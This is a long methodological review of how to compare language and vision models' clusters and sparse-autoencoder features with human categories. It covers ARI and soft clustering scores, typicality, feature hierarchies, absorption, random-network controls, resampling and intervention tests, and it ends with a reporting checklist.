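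Shani and colleagues write that every model's ARI, averaged over the three data sets, is significantly better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their own list, where Qwen1.5-32B's three values average slightly below zero. The AMI values in the list are also inconsistent with the main text. They are between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.10 for most decoders, but the average given in the text for static embeddings is 0.45. Some of the listed values for normalised mutual information are negative, which is impossible for the ordinary version of that measure. Until someone recomputes the scores, neither set of numbers is a safe estimate of how well these models recover human categories.

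The best-layer figures are probably somewhat too high. Shani and colleagues chose each model's layer by its agreement with the human categories, then reported that same agreement, which was the highest of several dozen scores. The effect may be small, since their AMI values hardly changed when k-means started from different random positions. Choosing the layer on one set of words and scoring it on another would avoid the problem.

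A model can also score low without grouping words strangely. Static embeddings contain much besides meaning, such as word length. Some of the human labels are also debatable. Rosch's 1973 birds include the bat, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's clothing includes the Band-Aid. A model that separated the bat from the birds would lose points if the reference labelled the bat a bird, though most people would agree with the model's grouping.

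ARI also couldn't show whether a word was near the edge of its cluster, because k-means discards that information. Shani and colleagues therefore tested typicality separately.

### Does weak typicality mean different concepts?

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar each word's embedding was to that of its category name (such as "robin" to "bird") and correlated these similarities with human ratings. Most models had correlations below 0.2. BERT-large had 0.38, 0.28 and 0.25 on the three data sets. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better on all three, with 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44. Correlations were also weak in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, which they tested with machine-translated words.

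They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure. The data support only a weaker version of this claim.

The main text describes similarity to the category name, but the captions of the detailed tables describe similarity to the centre of a cluster, so it isn't entirely clear which one the study used. The two can differ considerably. The embedding of "furniture" reflects how people use the word, for example in shop names and removal contracts, and need not be near the average of chair, table and bed. The captions also state that higher human scores mean less typical items. On that scale, a model that matched human judgments would have a negative correlation, so the positive values make sense only if someone reversed the scale first.

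Another problem is that the correlations seem to have been calculated over all 552 words together, instead of separately for each category. The tables mark a correlation of 0.084 as significant but not 0.082, which matches the cutoff of about 0.083 for 552 words at the 5 percent level.

Pooling items from different categories can hide good agreement within each category. Suppose a model ranks the items in each of ten equal-sized categories exactly as people do, but some category names are closer to all their members than others are. In the extreme case, every bird is closer to "bird" than any fruit is to "fruit", every fruit is closer to "fruit" than any vehicle is to "vehicle", and so on. The correlation within each category is then 1, but the pooled correlation is only about 0.1. Real similarity levels overlap, so pooling would lower the correlation less, but a pooled value of 0.15 could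 still hide fairly good agreement within categories. Standardising the similarities within each category before pooling would avoid this.

Other evidence suggests that the method doesn't fully explain the weak typicality scores. Word2Vec scored much higher under the same procedure. In 2021, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz used a different test, based on the probabilities that language models assign to sentences about an item and its category, and also found only modest agreement with people.

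Even strong evidence that a model captures typicality poorly wouldn't show that it differs from people on category membership. A model that places robin and penguin equally close to "bird" would fail the typicality test but might still be right about membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg collected membership judgements, but the typicality correlations don't use them.

ARI and typicality can rank real models differently. On the 1975 words, RoBERTa-large has an ARI of 0.14 and a typicality correlation of 0.04, while T5-large has an ARI of only 0.01 and a typicality correlation of 0.26. Choosing between them by ARI would therefore select the model whose similarities hardly follow human typicality. The same conflict appears within single models. In BERT-large, the three typicality correlations are lower at the layer with the highest AMI (−0.12, 0.15 and 0.03) than in the static embeddings.

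*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares two measures of similarity between words, the cosine similarity of their activations and the Jaccard index of their active SAE features. It uses AMI to test category boundaries at each layer, and it avoids the pooling problem by computing typicality correlations separately for each category. But the Jaccard index ignores how strongly a feature fires, and it is vulnerable to absorption, which can make apple look like a poor example of a fruit.

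### Compact clusters and human categories

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from a third test, which is that models compress meaning more aggressively than people. They score a grouping by adding two quantities, and lower totals are better:

- complexity, the number of bits that a word's cluster reveals about which word it is
- distortion, the average squared distance between a word's embedding and the centre of its cluster

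The clusters from every model scored better than the human categories. But k-means searches for clusters with a small total squared distance, which is the same as distortion apart from a constant factor, whereas people didn't form their categories from the model's embeddings. With the same number of clusters, k-means should therefore produce lower distortion than the human categories even if the model's geometry faithfully matched human similarity judgements. One could check this by running k-means on similarity data from people and comparing the result with people's own categories. If k-means produced lower distortion there too, the gap would be little evidence of how models differ from people.

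### Hierarchies built from image features

Clusters of word embeddings have only one level. Grandien and colleagues asked whether SAE features form hierarchies, such as a "tennis" feature with "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" below it. They trained six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP (trained on images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images alone), and Gemma 4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). Each SAE had about 6,144 features.

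Most SAEs produce a list of features without links between them, so the hierarchy has to come from the activations. Grandien and colleagues link a parent to a child if

(child's total activation on images where both fire) / (child's total activation on all images) ≥ 0.9

If the racket feature's activations add up to 100 and 93 of that comes from images where the tennis feature also fires, the tennis feature becomes a parent of the racket feature. The method then removes small isolated groups, features with very many children, and links that duplicate a longer path.

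The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Greatest depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Separate groups of features with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
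| Built-in parents and children | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

The hierarchies were therefore mostly two levels deep, except with nested sparsity levels. That design rebuilds the same activations several times, first with the 64 strongest features, then with 128, and so on. The sixth type, which adds one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, produced no hierarchy for CLIP. Its similar features rarely fire together, which the method for building hierarchies requires.

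Some of the groups are sensible by human standards. In the deepest hierarchy, a bird feature had a chicken feature below it, which had features for roosters, hens and eggs. But angels were also among the birds, presumably because of their wings. Another parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which are all related to the word "pool". Scoring against WordNet would count the billiards table as an error, though CLIP's captions could easily have suggested the link.

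### Seven measures and a check against ImageNet

To judge the hierarchies without human labels, Grandien and colleagues propose six measures and borrow a seventh, coherence, from earlier work.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Coherence | how alike the images that activate a feature are |
| Abstractness | share of links where the child is more coherent than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | how alike the images for a parent's children are |
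| Implication | how often the parent fires when the child does |
| Dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
| Refinement | how often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | rank correlation between a parent and its strongest child, over images where any child fires |

The standard SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity but poorly on dominance, refinement and conditional correlation. The SAE with built-in parents and children did well on refinement, because its features fire together by design, but the activation strengths of parents and children were still poorly correlated. Its abstractness score was close to zero, because most children were less coherent than their parents. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images for one of its children had nothing obvious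 in common. These results confirm that a hierarchy imposed by the architecture isn't evidence of a hierarchy of concepts.

High implication scores should be interpreted with similar caution. The rule for creating a link already requires the parent to fire on about 90 percent of the child's activation, which nearly guarantees a high score. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked features by the similarity of their activations, implication scores fell substantially.

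The ImageNet check tests the measures themselves by applying them to ImageNet's own hierarchy, using up to 1,000 images per class and treating class membership as a feature that is either on or off. Coherence averaged 0.69 and sibling similarity 0.86, and the child was more coherent than its parent in 94 percent of links. The last figure is reassuring, since a measure of abstractness should at least work on a hierarchy made by people.

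The check couldn't cover the measures based on activation strength. Membership in ImageNet classes is on-off, and every image of a child class also belongs to the parent, so implication, dominance and refinement would always be 1. The conditional correlation would be undefined, because the parent and its strongest child would both always be 1. The check also didn't compare any SAE hierarchy with ImageNet's. An SAE that consistently grouped animals by background colour might score well on all seven measures.

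### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also found soft absorption, in which the general feature still fires but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A researcher could miss this, as a small invented example shows.

| Image | Tennis feature | Racket feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both features fire on all three images. With a cut-off of zero, every image belongs fully to both groups, and implication is 1. Yet the conditional correlation is −1, because the racket feature is strongest where the tennis feature is weakest. If an analyst instead hardens the memberships into single labels, images 1 and 2 get "tennis" and image 3, the clearest picture of a racket, gets "racket". ARI against a reference in which all three are labelled tennis then falls from 1 to 0.

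In the real data, the average conditional correlation was above zero for every type of SAE, so parents usually strengthened along with their children. But every type also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation, so soft absorption is common, though it doesn't happen in most cases. Matryoshka designs were also prone to it. The trends were similar for all three image networks, which suggests that the cause is SAE training rather than the network being studied.

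Some weakening of a parent concept is reasonable. Grandien and colleagues point out that a network may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that it shows a chicken's egg. They therefore interpret dominance and conditional correlation as averages over many images, not as rules that hold for every image.

They suggest that less sparse SAEs might help, since sparsity encourages absorption. But less sparsity could bring back redundant features, which are already a problem in the deepest hierarchy. About 1,700 of its features for CLIP fired on largely the same images as a sibling feature, with an overlap above 0.5. Such near-duplicates would lower a score like Omega even if each matched a human category.

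### Features matched with human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) has a human reference for its SAEs, which Grandien and colleagues lacked. The reference comes from two collections of labelled photographs. CUB labels birds with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO labels 80 kinds of objects in everyday scenes. An image can have many labels, so the reference is an overlapping clustering.

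In one study, researchers trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on representations from CLIP and DINOv2. They counted a feature as active on an image if its activation was above zero, and used the F1 score to measure how well it matched an attribute.

A single feature often covers only part of an attribute, so the method also matches small groups of features. It first picks the feature that best fits the attribute, removes the images that feature covers, and picks the feature that best fits the remaining images. It repeats this until adding a feature no longer improves the overall F1.

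Suppose 10 images show a striped belly. Feature A fires on 6 of them and on no others. Feature B fires on 3 of the remaining 4 and on one image without stripes. Feature C fires on all 10 and on 10 others. Their F1 scores are 0.75, 0.43 and 0.67, so A is the best single match. B best fits the four striped images that A misses. Together, A and B fire on 9 of the 10 striped images and one without stripes, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Adding C would add many images without stripes and lower the score to about 0.67, so the method stops.

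Groups chosen this way matched the annotations better than single features did for all four types of SAE. When the method could use up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. For one Matryoshka SAE on COCO, combining the ten features with the best individual scores gave a score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the stepwise method.

Those scores measure improvement over an SAE with random weights. This correction is needed because larger dictionaries have more chances of a lucky match. An untrained SAE's raw score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Every trained SAE scored well below a simple classifier trained on the network's representations with the human labels. The network therefore contained information that the SAEs missed, so a low match between SAE features and human attributes can't be attributed to the network alone.

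Several apparent errors were differences in detail between the features and the labels. One group of features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including birds that are orange underneath. A feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. Labels were also missing for some birds with striped breasts, so features that correctly responded to those birds were scored as wrong.

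### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute just because the two tend to occur together, as with the tennis scenes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, such as a bird with a solid breast and one with a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one kind of object. If the matched features represent the attribute, at least one should switch on when the attribute appears, and all should be off after it disappears. The score is the average change after an addition minus the average change after a removal.

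The results of this test sometimes conflicted with the matching score. For standard SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, increasing the dictionary size improved the match with the annotations up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Across all the SAEs for birds, the two scores were positively correlated. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero with groups of features and negative with single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size as the best compromise.

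They also checked whether the matched features reacted to the wrong edits. When an edit left an attribute unchanged, the group matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 12 percent of cases for scenes and 21 percent for birds. They consider these rates low, although 21 percent is not negligible. Some of this switching may have occurred because the generator altered more than the intended attribute, since a blind recheck rejected about 11 percent of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

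The study preserves overlap but ignores how strongly features fire. A feature that fires at 0.01 counts as much as one that fires at 10, so the study would not detect soft absorption or a model that responded most strongly to poor examples of stripes. Klotz and colleagues did this on purpose, because they consider a feature poorly separated if it represents different concepts at different strengths. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths, which was competitive on scenes with small dictionaries but did much worse on birds.

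That comparison doesn't show that strength is irrelevant to human concepts, because the annotations only record whether an attribute is present, so a method that preserves degrees gets no credit for them. CUB also includes its annotators' confidence ratings, which Klotz and colleagues used to choose attributes and reference images for the edited pairs. Those ratings could serve as a rough graded reference, although they may depend on photo quality as well as on the attribute.

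### A soft Rand index for vision models

One study, *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025), scores graded memberships directly. It compares four vision transformers, a common type of image network, trained with different amounts of supervision. It defines a concept as a curved region, or manifold, in a network's activations and describes each input by how close it is to each concept. In a sanity check, this definition worked better for comparing networks than definitions based on straight directions.

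In the preprint *Beyond Scalars* (2024), Vielhaben and colleagues compare concept memberships using a generalised Rand index, the concordance score of Hüllermeier and colleagues. They then divide the total score into contributions from pairs of concepts, which can show that two networks with the same overall score share different concepts.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that networks trained with more supervision tended to have less semantically organised representations. They compared four networks, so it is difficult to separate the effect of supervision from other differences in training.

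The index has no correction for chance, so raw values from networks with different numbers of concepts are hard to compare.

The preprint mostly compares networks with one another, but it also compares their concepts with ImageNet's labels. The soft score loses much of its advantage in that comparison because each image has only one label. As with the hard taxonomy of foods, a network could swap the memberships of a clear and a blurred photograph of a robin without changing its score.

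### WordNet, everyday objects and earlier work on BERT

Related studies have not used clusters. In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues used WordNet to estimate directions for more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and Llama 3. Their theory predicts that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", should be perpendicular to the general concept's direction, and the estimates largely matched this prediction. This is evidence that the models encode WordNet's hierarchy in a regular way. But the directions came from WordNet's word lists, so the method couldn't discover that a model groups the words differently.

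Also in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave language models, including one that accepts images, the odd-one-out task from the THINGS project and collected 4.7 million answers about its 1,854 objects. From these they derived 66 graded dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret and resembled those found for people. An object can score highly on several dimensions, so it doesn't have to belong to a single category. However, the answers reflect the models' behaviour, and their internal groups might be different.

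Both studies differ from the approach common a few years earlier. In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's representations of words in sentences and had people label the clusters. Some clusters, such as types of animals or demographic groups, didn't match any of the standard schemes used for comparison, such as parts of speech. Others combined meaning with grammar or word form. A poor match with a linguistic taxonomy could thus mean that BERT had learned a sensible category that the taxonomy lacked. But the study assigned each occurrence of a word to only one cluster, so it couldn't show that an occurrence fitted two equally well.

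### How much direct evidence there is

The four main studies scored the following kinds of memberships.

| Study | Network side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | one cluster per word | one category per word, with typicality tested separately |
| Grandien and colleagues | overlapping features with graded strengths | none for the SAE hierarchies |
| Klotz and colleagues | overlapping features, on or off | overlapping attributes, present or absent |
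| Vielhaben and colleagues | graded memberships | one ImageNet label per image |

Only Vielhaben and colleagues applied a soft score to graded memberships, and only Klotz and colleagues scored overlapping groups against overlapping human labels. None of the four studies compared a network's graded memberships with graded human memberships, so there is no direct evidence that ARI has hidden a disagreement between the two in a real network.

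Indirect evidence makes it plausible that the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) misses some disagreement between networks' categories and human ones. RoBERTa-large and T5-large change order depending on whether they are ranked by ARI or by typicality, and soft absorption shows that activation strengths can vary in ways that on-off scores ignore. But the typicality values may depend on the similarity measure and on pooling, and soft absorption seems to come from sparse autoencoder training. Neither finding shows how much disagreement ARI would miss in a network's own categories.

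Existing human data would be enough for a direct test. Shani and colleagues have published the three sets of norms in machine-readable form, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's data include membership judgements as well as typicality ratings. A researcher could compute graded memberships for those 449 words from one of the models and score them with ACI and the adjusted frand index. The researcher could then assign each word to a single category in both the model and human data and compute ARI.

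## Finding, checking and reporting the disagreement

Once the memberships and the reference are ready, computing a score takes minutes, but it takes longer to find where they disagree and whether the disagreement comes from the network or from the analysis. The steps below also work for judging someone else's result if they have released the memberships.

### The claim

"The network has our concepts" could mean that the network groups the same items together as people do, treats the same items as central, or assigns the same items to several groups. ARI is relevant only to the first. A claim about central items needs a soft score and graded human data. A claim about multiple membership needs a score for overlapping groups and a reference that records all of an item's categories. A study with one human label per item can support only a claim about agreement with those labels, whatever score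 it uses.

It is best to write the claim down before computing anything. With half a dozen scores available, at least one will usually look good.

### Memberships first, scores second

An item's gap is its strongest membership minus its second strongest. A small gap means a slight change could flip the item's label. For people, tomato and cucumber have gaps of 0.2 and the other four foods have gaps of 0.8. In the model, apple and carrot have the small gaps.

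Separate histograms of people's gaps and the model's gaps would look identical, each with two foods at 0.2 and four at 0.8. A scatter plot of people's gaps against the model's shows the difference, because only orange and cabbage lie on the diagonal.

The next items to report are ARI, a suitable soft score, and that soft score for the human memberships compared with themselves. For the foods, ARI is 1, ACI is 0.19 and the ACI self-comparison is 1, so there is a real difference in grading. If sARI were used instead, the score would be −0.12 and the self-comparison −0.01, so a reader would know not to interpret the low score as disagreement.

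The analyst should then correlate the network's memberships with human ratings separately within each category. In this example, the correlation is −0.5 for both fruits and vegetables. Correlations from small categories are very uncertain. With 10 items, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent interval of about −0.19 to 0.86, which narrows to about 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 items.

### Which pairs and clusters disagree

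The concordance score is an average over pairs, so the analyst can list the pairs that lower it. Among the food pairs, apple–carrot and tomato–cucumber each have a disagreement of 0.6, and no other pair exceeds 0.3.

Ranking items by their total disagreement does not show which foods changed, because every food has a total of 1.2, including orange and cabbage, whose memberships are the same on both sides. Gates and colleagues suggest looking at how item scores are distributed. A flat distribution means that the clusterings differ equally across all items, while a skewed one means that a few items account for most of the difference. The distribution for the foods is flat, although only four of the six changed.

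Splitting the disagreement by direction solves this problem. Amodio and colleagues give separate formulas for pairs that are closer in the first partition and pairs that are closer in the second.

| Food | Disagreement from pairs closer for people | Disagreement from pairs closer in the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| orange | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| tomato | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
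| carrot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| cabbage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| cucumber | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Apple and carrot are closer to other foods in the model than they are for people, as happens when an item moves towards the boundary. Tomato and cucumber have moved away from it. The two directions cancel for orange and cabbage. Subtracting the memberships directly is simpler if the analyst knows which network cluster corresponds to "fruit", but the pair method works without that knowledge.

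Averaging the disagreement over blocks of pairs shows which categories are involved. The average is 0.2 for pairs of fruits, 0.2 for pairs of vegetables and 0.27 for pairs of a fruit and a vegetable. The mixed pairs account for 2.4 of the total disagreement of 3.6.

For hard labels, the table that cross-classifies items by category and cluster is easier to read than a list of pairs. Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, matches each category with a different cluster so as to maximise the overall result. With k categories, each one's score is

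(share of its items in the matched cluster − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

In the eight-word example from the start, with tomato as a vegetable, three of the five fruits and two of the three vegetables are in their matched clusters. Fruits score 0.20 and vegetables 0.33, averaging 0.27, while ARI is −0.08. The average is positive partly because the method uses the most favourable matching and doesn't correct for chance. The method is more useful for comparing categories than for judging overall agreement.

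### Sampling pairs in large data sets

A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs. Computing ARI doesn't require going through them, since the cross-classification table gives the exact pair counts, but computing some soft scores does. For those, the analyst can draw pairs at random and average the disagreement over the sample. Each pair's disagreement is between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average over a million random pairs is at most 0.0005. If the chance level of disagreement is about 0.3, as for the foods, this adds less than 0.002 to the uncertainty of ACI.

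Many small categories make sampling less precise. With 1,000 equal categories and nearly hard memberships, unrelated partitions would disagree on only about 0.2 percent of pairs. An adjusted score near 0.5, estimated from the same million pairs, would then have a standard error of almost 0.02. To reduce this error, one can sample separately from pairs in the same human category, pairs that share only a network cluster, and all other pairs, then weight each group's average by its true share of pairs.

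Drawing pairs from the whole data set is better than picking a small set of items and using all their pairs. A random set of 1,414 tokens gives about a million pairs, but the result depends heavily on which tokens are in the set.

### Shuffled labels and resampled items

An adjusted score above zero can arise by chance because scores for unrelated groupings vary around zero. To check for this, the analyst can randomly shuffle one grouping's memberships among the items many times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the observed one.

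This check shows that chance could plausibly explain the agreement on six foods. The model's memberships can be assigned to the foods in 180 distinct ways, and 44 of them (24 percent) give a concordance at least as high as the observed 0.76. An ARI of 1 would also arise by chance 10 percent of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to choose which three foods get the label "fruit" produce the same two groups as people's.

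Shuffling is also necessary when comparing individual columns of memberships. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 162 image networks by 50 dimensions, with every image having a nonnegative strength on each dimension. Even unrelated dimensions of this kind have some positive cosine similarity, so the researchers shuffled the images to find the similarity expected by chance.

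The shuffled analysis has to repeat any selection step in the real one. An analyst who reports the best of 30 layers should compare its score with the best of 30 shuffled scores. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a method that matches a network's objects with people's. It ran the method 500 times and reported the highest matching rate. To find the chance level, it took the best of 500 random matchings and repeated this 1,000 times.

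Shuffling doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of items. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* criticises ARI's usual chance correction for ignoring this source of randomness. The bootstrap, the standard way to estimate it, draws a new list of the same length with replacement, so some words appear more than once. Two copies of "apple" always share a cluster in both groupings and so count as agreement. In these resamples, two unrelated groupings of 449 words into 18 equal clusters would average an ARI of about 0.04 instead of 0. That is as large as many of the values Shani and colleagues listed for McCloskey and Glucksberg's 449 words.

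The analyst can leave out pairs of copies or draw random halves of the list without replacement. For a score that behaves like an average, the spread across random halves roughly equals the standard error for the full list.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights still preserves much of the structure of its input. If its clusters match a human taxonomy as well as a trained network's do, the match isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

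The clearest warning comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and used 32 features at a time. As another control, they replaced the trained models' token embeddings with random noise, so that a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

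A large language model then wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and used it to predict which marked words activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the predictions were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones. With the noise input, their accuracy was close to chance. In smaller models, the predictions were less accurate with random weights than with trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

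Features from the random models tended to respond to a single token or a few. One fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores don't show a difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

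They didn't compare anything with a human taxonomy, but the same problem could easily arise in such a comparison. A random network might group "blackberry" with "blackcurrant" because they share a word piece, and this would count as agreement with the human category "fruit". In images, shared colour could have the same effect. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2025) tested how well image networks predict people's judgements of similarity in charts and symbols. For colour, networks with random weights did only slightly worse than trained ones.

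Later studies have tested SAEs more directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but restricted parts of the SAE to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72.

These numbers make the SAEs look worse than they are, because the most successful baseline wasn't very random. Its feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, so they could still learn a lot. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. In another type of SAE, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. However, fixed random directions still matched trained ones, at 0.70 accuracy,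 in one test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment, so a completely fixed random dictionary is a useful control for best-match scores.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and checked whether each feature had a close match in the other SAEs. A large share of features reappeared nearly every time on a trained GPT-2, but hardly any did on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic descriptions of those features could still score well.

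The control has to go through exactly the same processing as the trained network. An earlier report found that an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces this result to a normalisation convention that let the overall strength of the response to each image dominate the comparison, especially for the untrained network. In a second data set with eight people, the untrained network never beat the trained one under that data set's standard normalisation.

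### Seeds, settings and raters

A disagreement is a finding about the network only if it persists when the analyst retrains the SAE or restarts the clustering. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

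The unstable features were less arbitrary than this suggests, because as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each SAE divided that region differently. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also found that SAEs from three random starts differed in their individual features but gave nearly identical results for global properties. An analyst comparing clusters with a taxonomy should therefore check whether the items' memberships are stable, since memberships can be stable even when individual features are not.

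Rerunning the clustering also separates errors that change between runs from errors that recur. Gates and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits 100 times with k-means. Some images of 3s and 8s ended up in different groups from run to run, while some 1s and 9s were wrong in the same way each time. Only the consistent errors suggest that the network or the data organise the items differently from people.

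The analyst should also vary the temperature, the cut-off for activations and the level of the taxonomy, and report the range of scores. Changing the items is also worthwhile. When Mahner and colleagues replaced their object photographs with pictures of cluttered scenes, their ranking of the 162 networks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81. Keeping only 32 randomly chosen networks changed the ranking much less (0.97).

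Finally, the analyst should compare the score with the ceiling estimated from two random halves of the human raters. Each half is noisier than the full group, so the estimate is slightly too low. Mahner and colleagues made a similar comparison for networks. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, but repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed with each other at only 0.84, so the score was 64 percent of what was achievable.

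### Reading ARI and a soft score together

In the table, "high" means close to the ceiling set by the human raters, and "low" means well below it. The soft score should be one that reaches its maximum when a clustering is compared with itself, such as ACI or the adjusted frand index.

| ARI | Soft score | Innocent explanation | Substantive explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | the input alone produces the groups, or the analyst tuned settings on the same items | the network shares people's groups and their grading | untrained network; new items; correlations within categories |
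| high | low | one side is softer because of its temperature or clustering method | same boundaries, but different central items | fit the temperature on half of the items and score the rest; correlations within categories |
| low | high | a few items with small gaps changed labels | the boundary is in a different place, though the items keep their distances from one another | gap plot; leave out items with small gaps; adjusted frand index |
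| low | low | different taxonomy level, split SAE features or an unreliable reference | the network puts different items together | counts of pairs together on only one side; other levels; a second SAE; halves of the raters |

A single food is enough to produce the pattern in the third row. If people's fruit membership for tomato drops from 0.60 to 0.49 and nothing else changes, the ARI between the old and new memberships is 0.32, while ACI is 0.88.

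If the reference taxonomy is a hard partition, two high scores don't show whether the clusters' graded memberships match human judgments of typicality. Only correlations with human ratings can show that.

The last row gives another check, which is to train a classifier on the network's activations and test whether it can predict the human categories of new items. If it can, the network contains the information and the clustering method missed it. If it can't, the low scores are more likely to reflect the network itself, though a simple classifier might miss a category that the network stores in a complicated way.

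### Agreement and use

No agreement score shows whether the network uses a grouping in its computation. An untrained language model's activations can match some human categories because of patterns in the text, but its predictions are very poor, so it isn't using those categories for anything useful. Even in a trained network, later layers may not use a distinction that an analyst can read from an earlier layer.

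Testing for use requires changing the activations and observing the output. Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL, which replaces some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan. The model should still complete other facts correctly, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of success at making the intended change and success at avoiding unintended ones.

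RAVEL learns which features to swap, so it shows whether a dictionary contains suitable features, not whether the model uses a particular cluster. To test a cluster, the analyst should choose the features in advance. For example, they could copy the activations of all features in the fruit cluster from "apple" to "carrot" and see whether the model becomes more likely to call a carrot a fruit or put it in a dessert. The model should still describe the carrot as orange and crunchy.

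The same test can check whether the model uses its own grading. In the food example, tomato is a central fruit in the model and apple is borderline, while people grade them the other way round. If the model uses its own grading, copying the fruit features from tomato should change its answers about the carrot more than copying them from apple. If apple has the larger effect, the model's behaviour is closer to people's grading than its memberships are.

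The edit also needs a control, such as random directions. A score of 0.6 on RAVEL would be no better than what completely fixed random directions achieved. Another control is to change features outside the cluster that have a similar total activity. Gerasimov and colleagues used this idea when they switched off features and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Unstable features fire less often, so they switched off four of them for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still worsened prediction far more. This test shows which features affect prediction in general, but not which ones the model uses to tell fruit from vegetables.

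A negative result is harder to interpret, because switching off the fruit feature may have no effect on apples if the apple feature has absorbed the fruit direction. The analyst would have to edit both features before concluding that the model doesn't use the category.

### Reporting checklist

- the claim (labels, grading or overlaps), and whether it came before the scores
- the source of the human reference, its level, and the number of items left out
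- the layer, clustering method, temperature or cut-off, and how the analyst chose them
- a plot of the gaps for both sides
- ARI, the soft score, its self-comparison value, its raw value and its chance level
- correlations with human ratings within each category, with the number of items
- the pairs and categories that contribute most, split by direction
- scores for shuffled labels, an untrained network and, for SAEs, a random dictionary
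- the range over seeds, settings and resampled items
- agreement between halves of the human raters
- the result of an intervention test, or a plain statement that the study didn't test use
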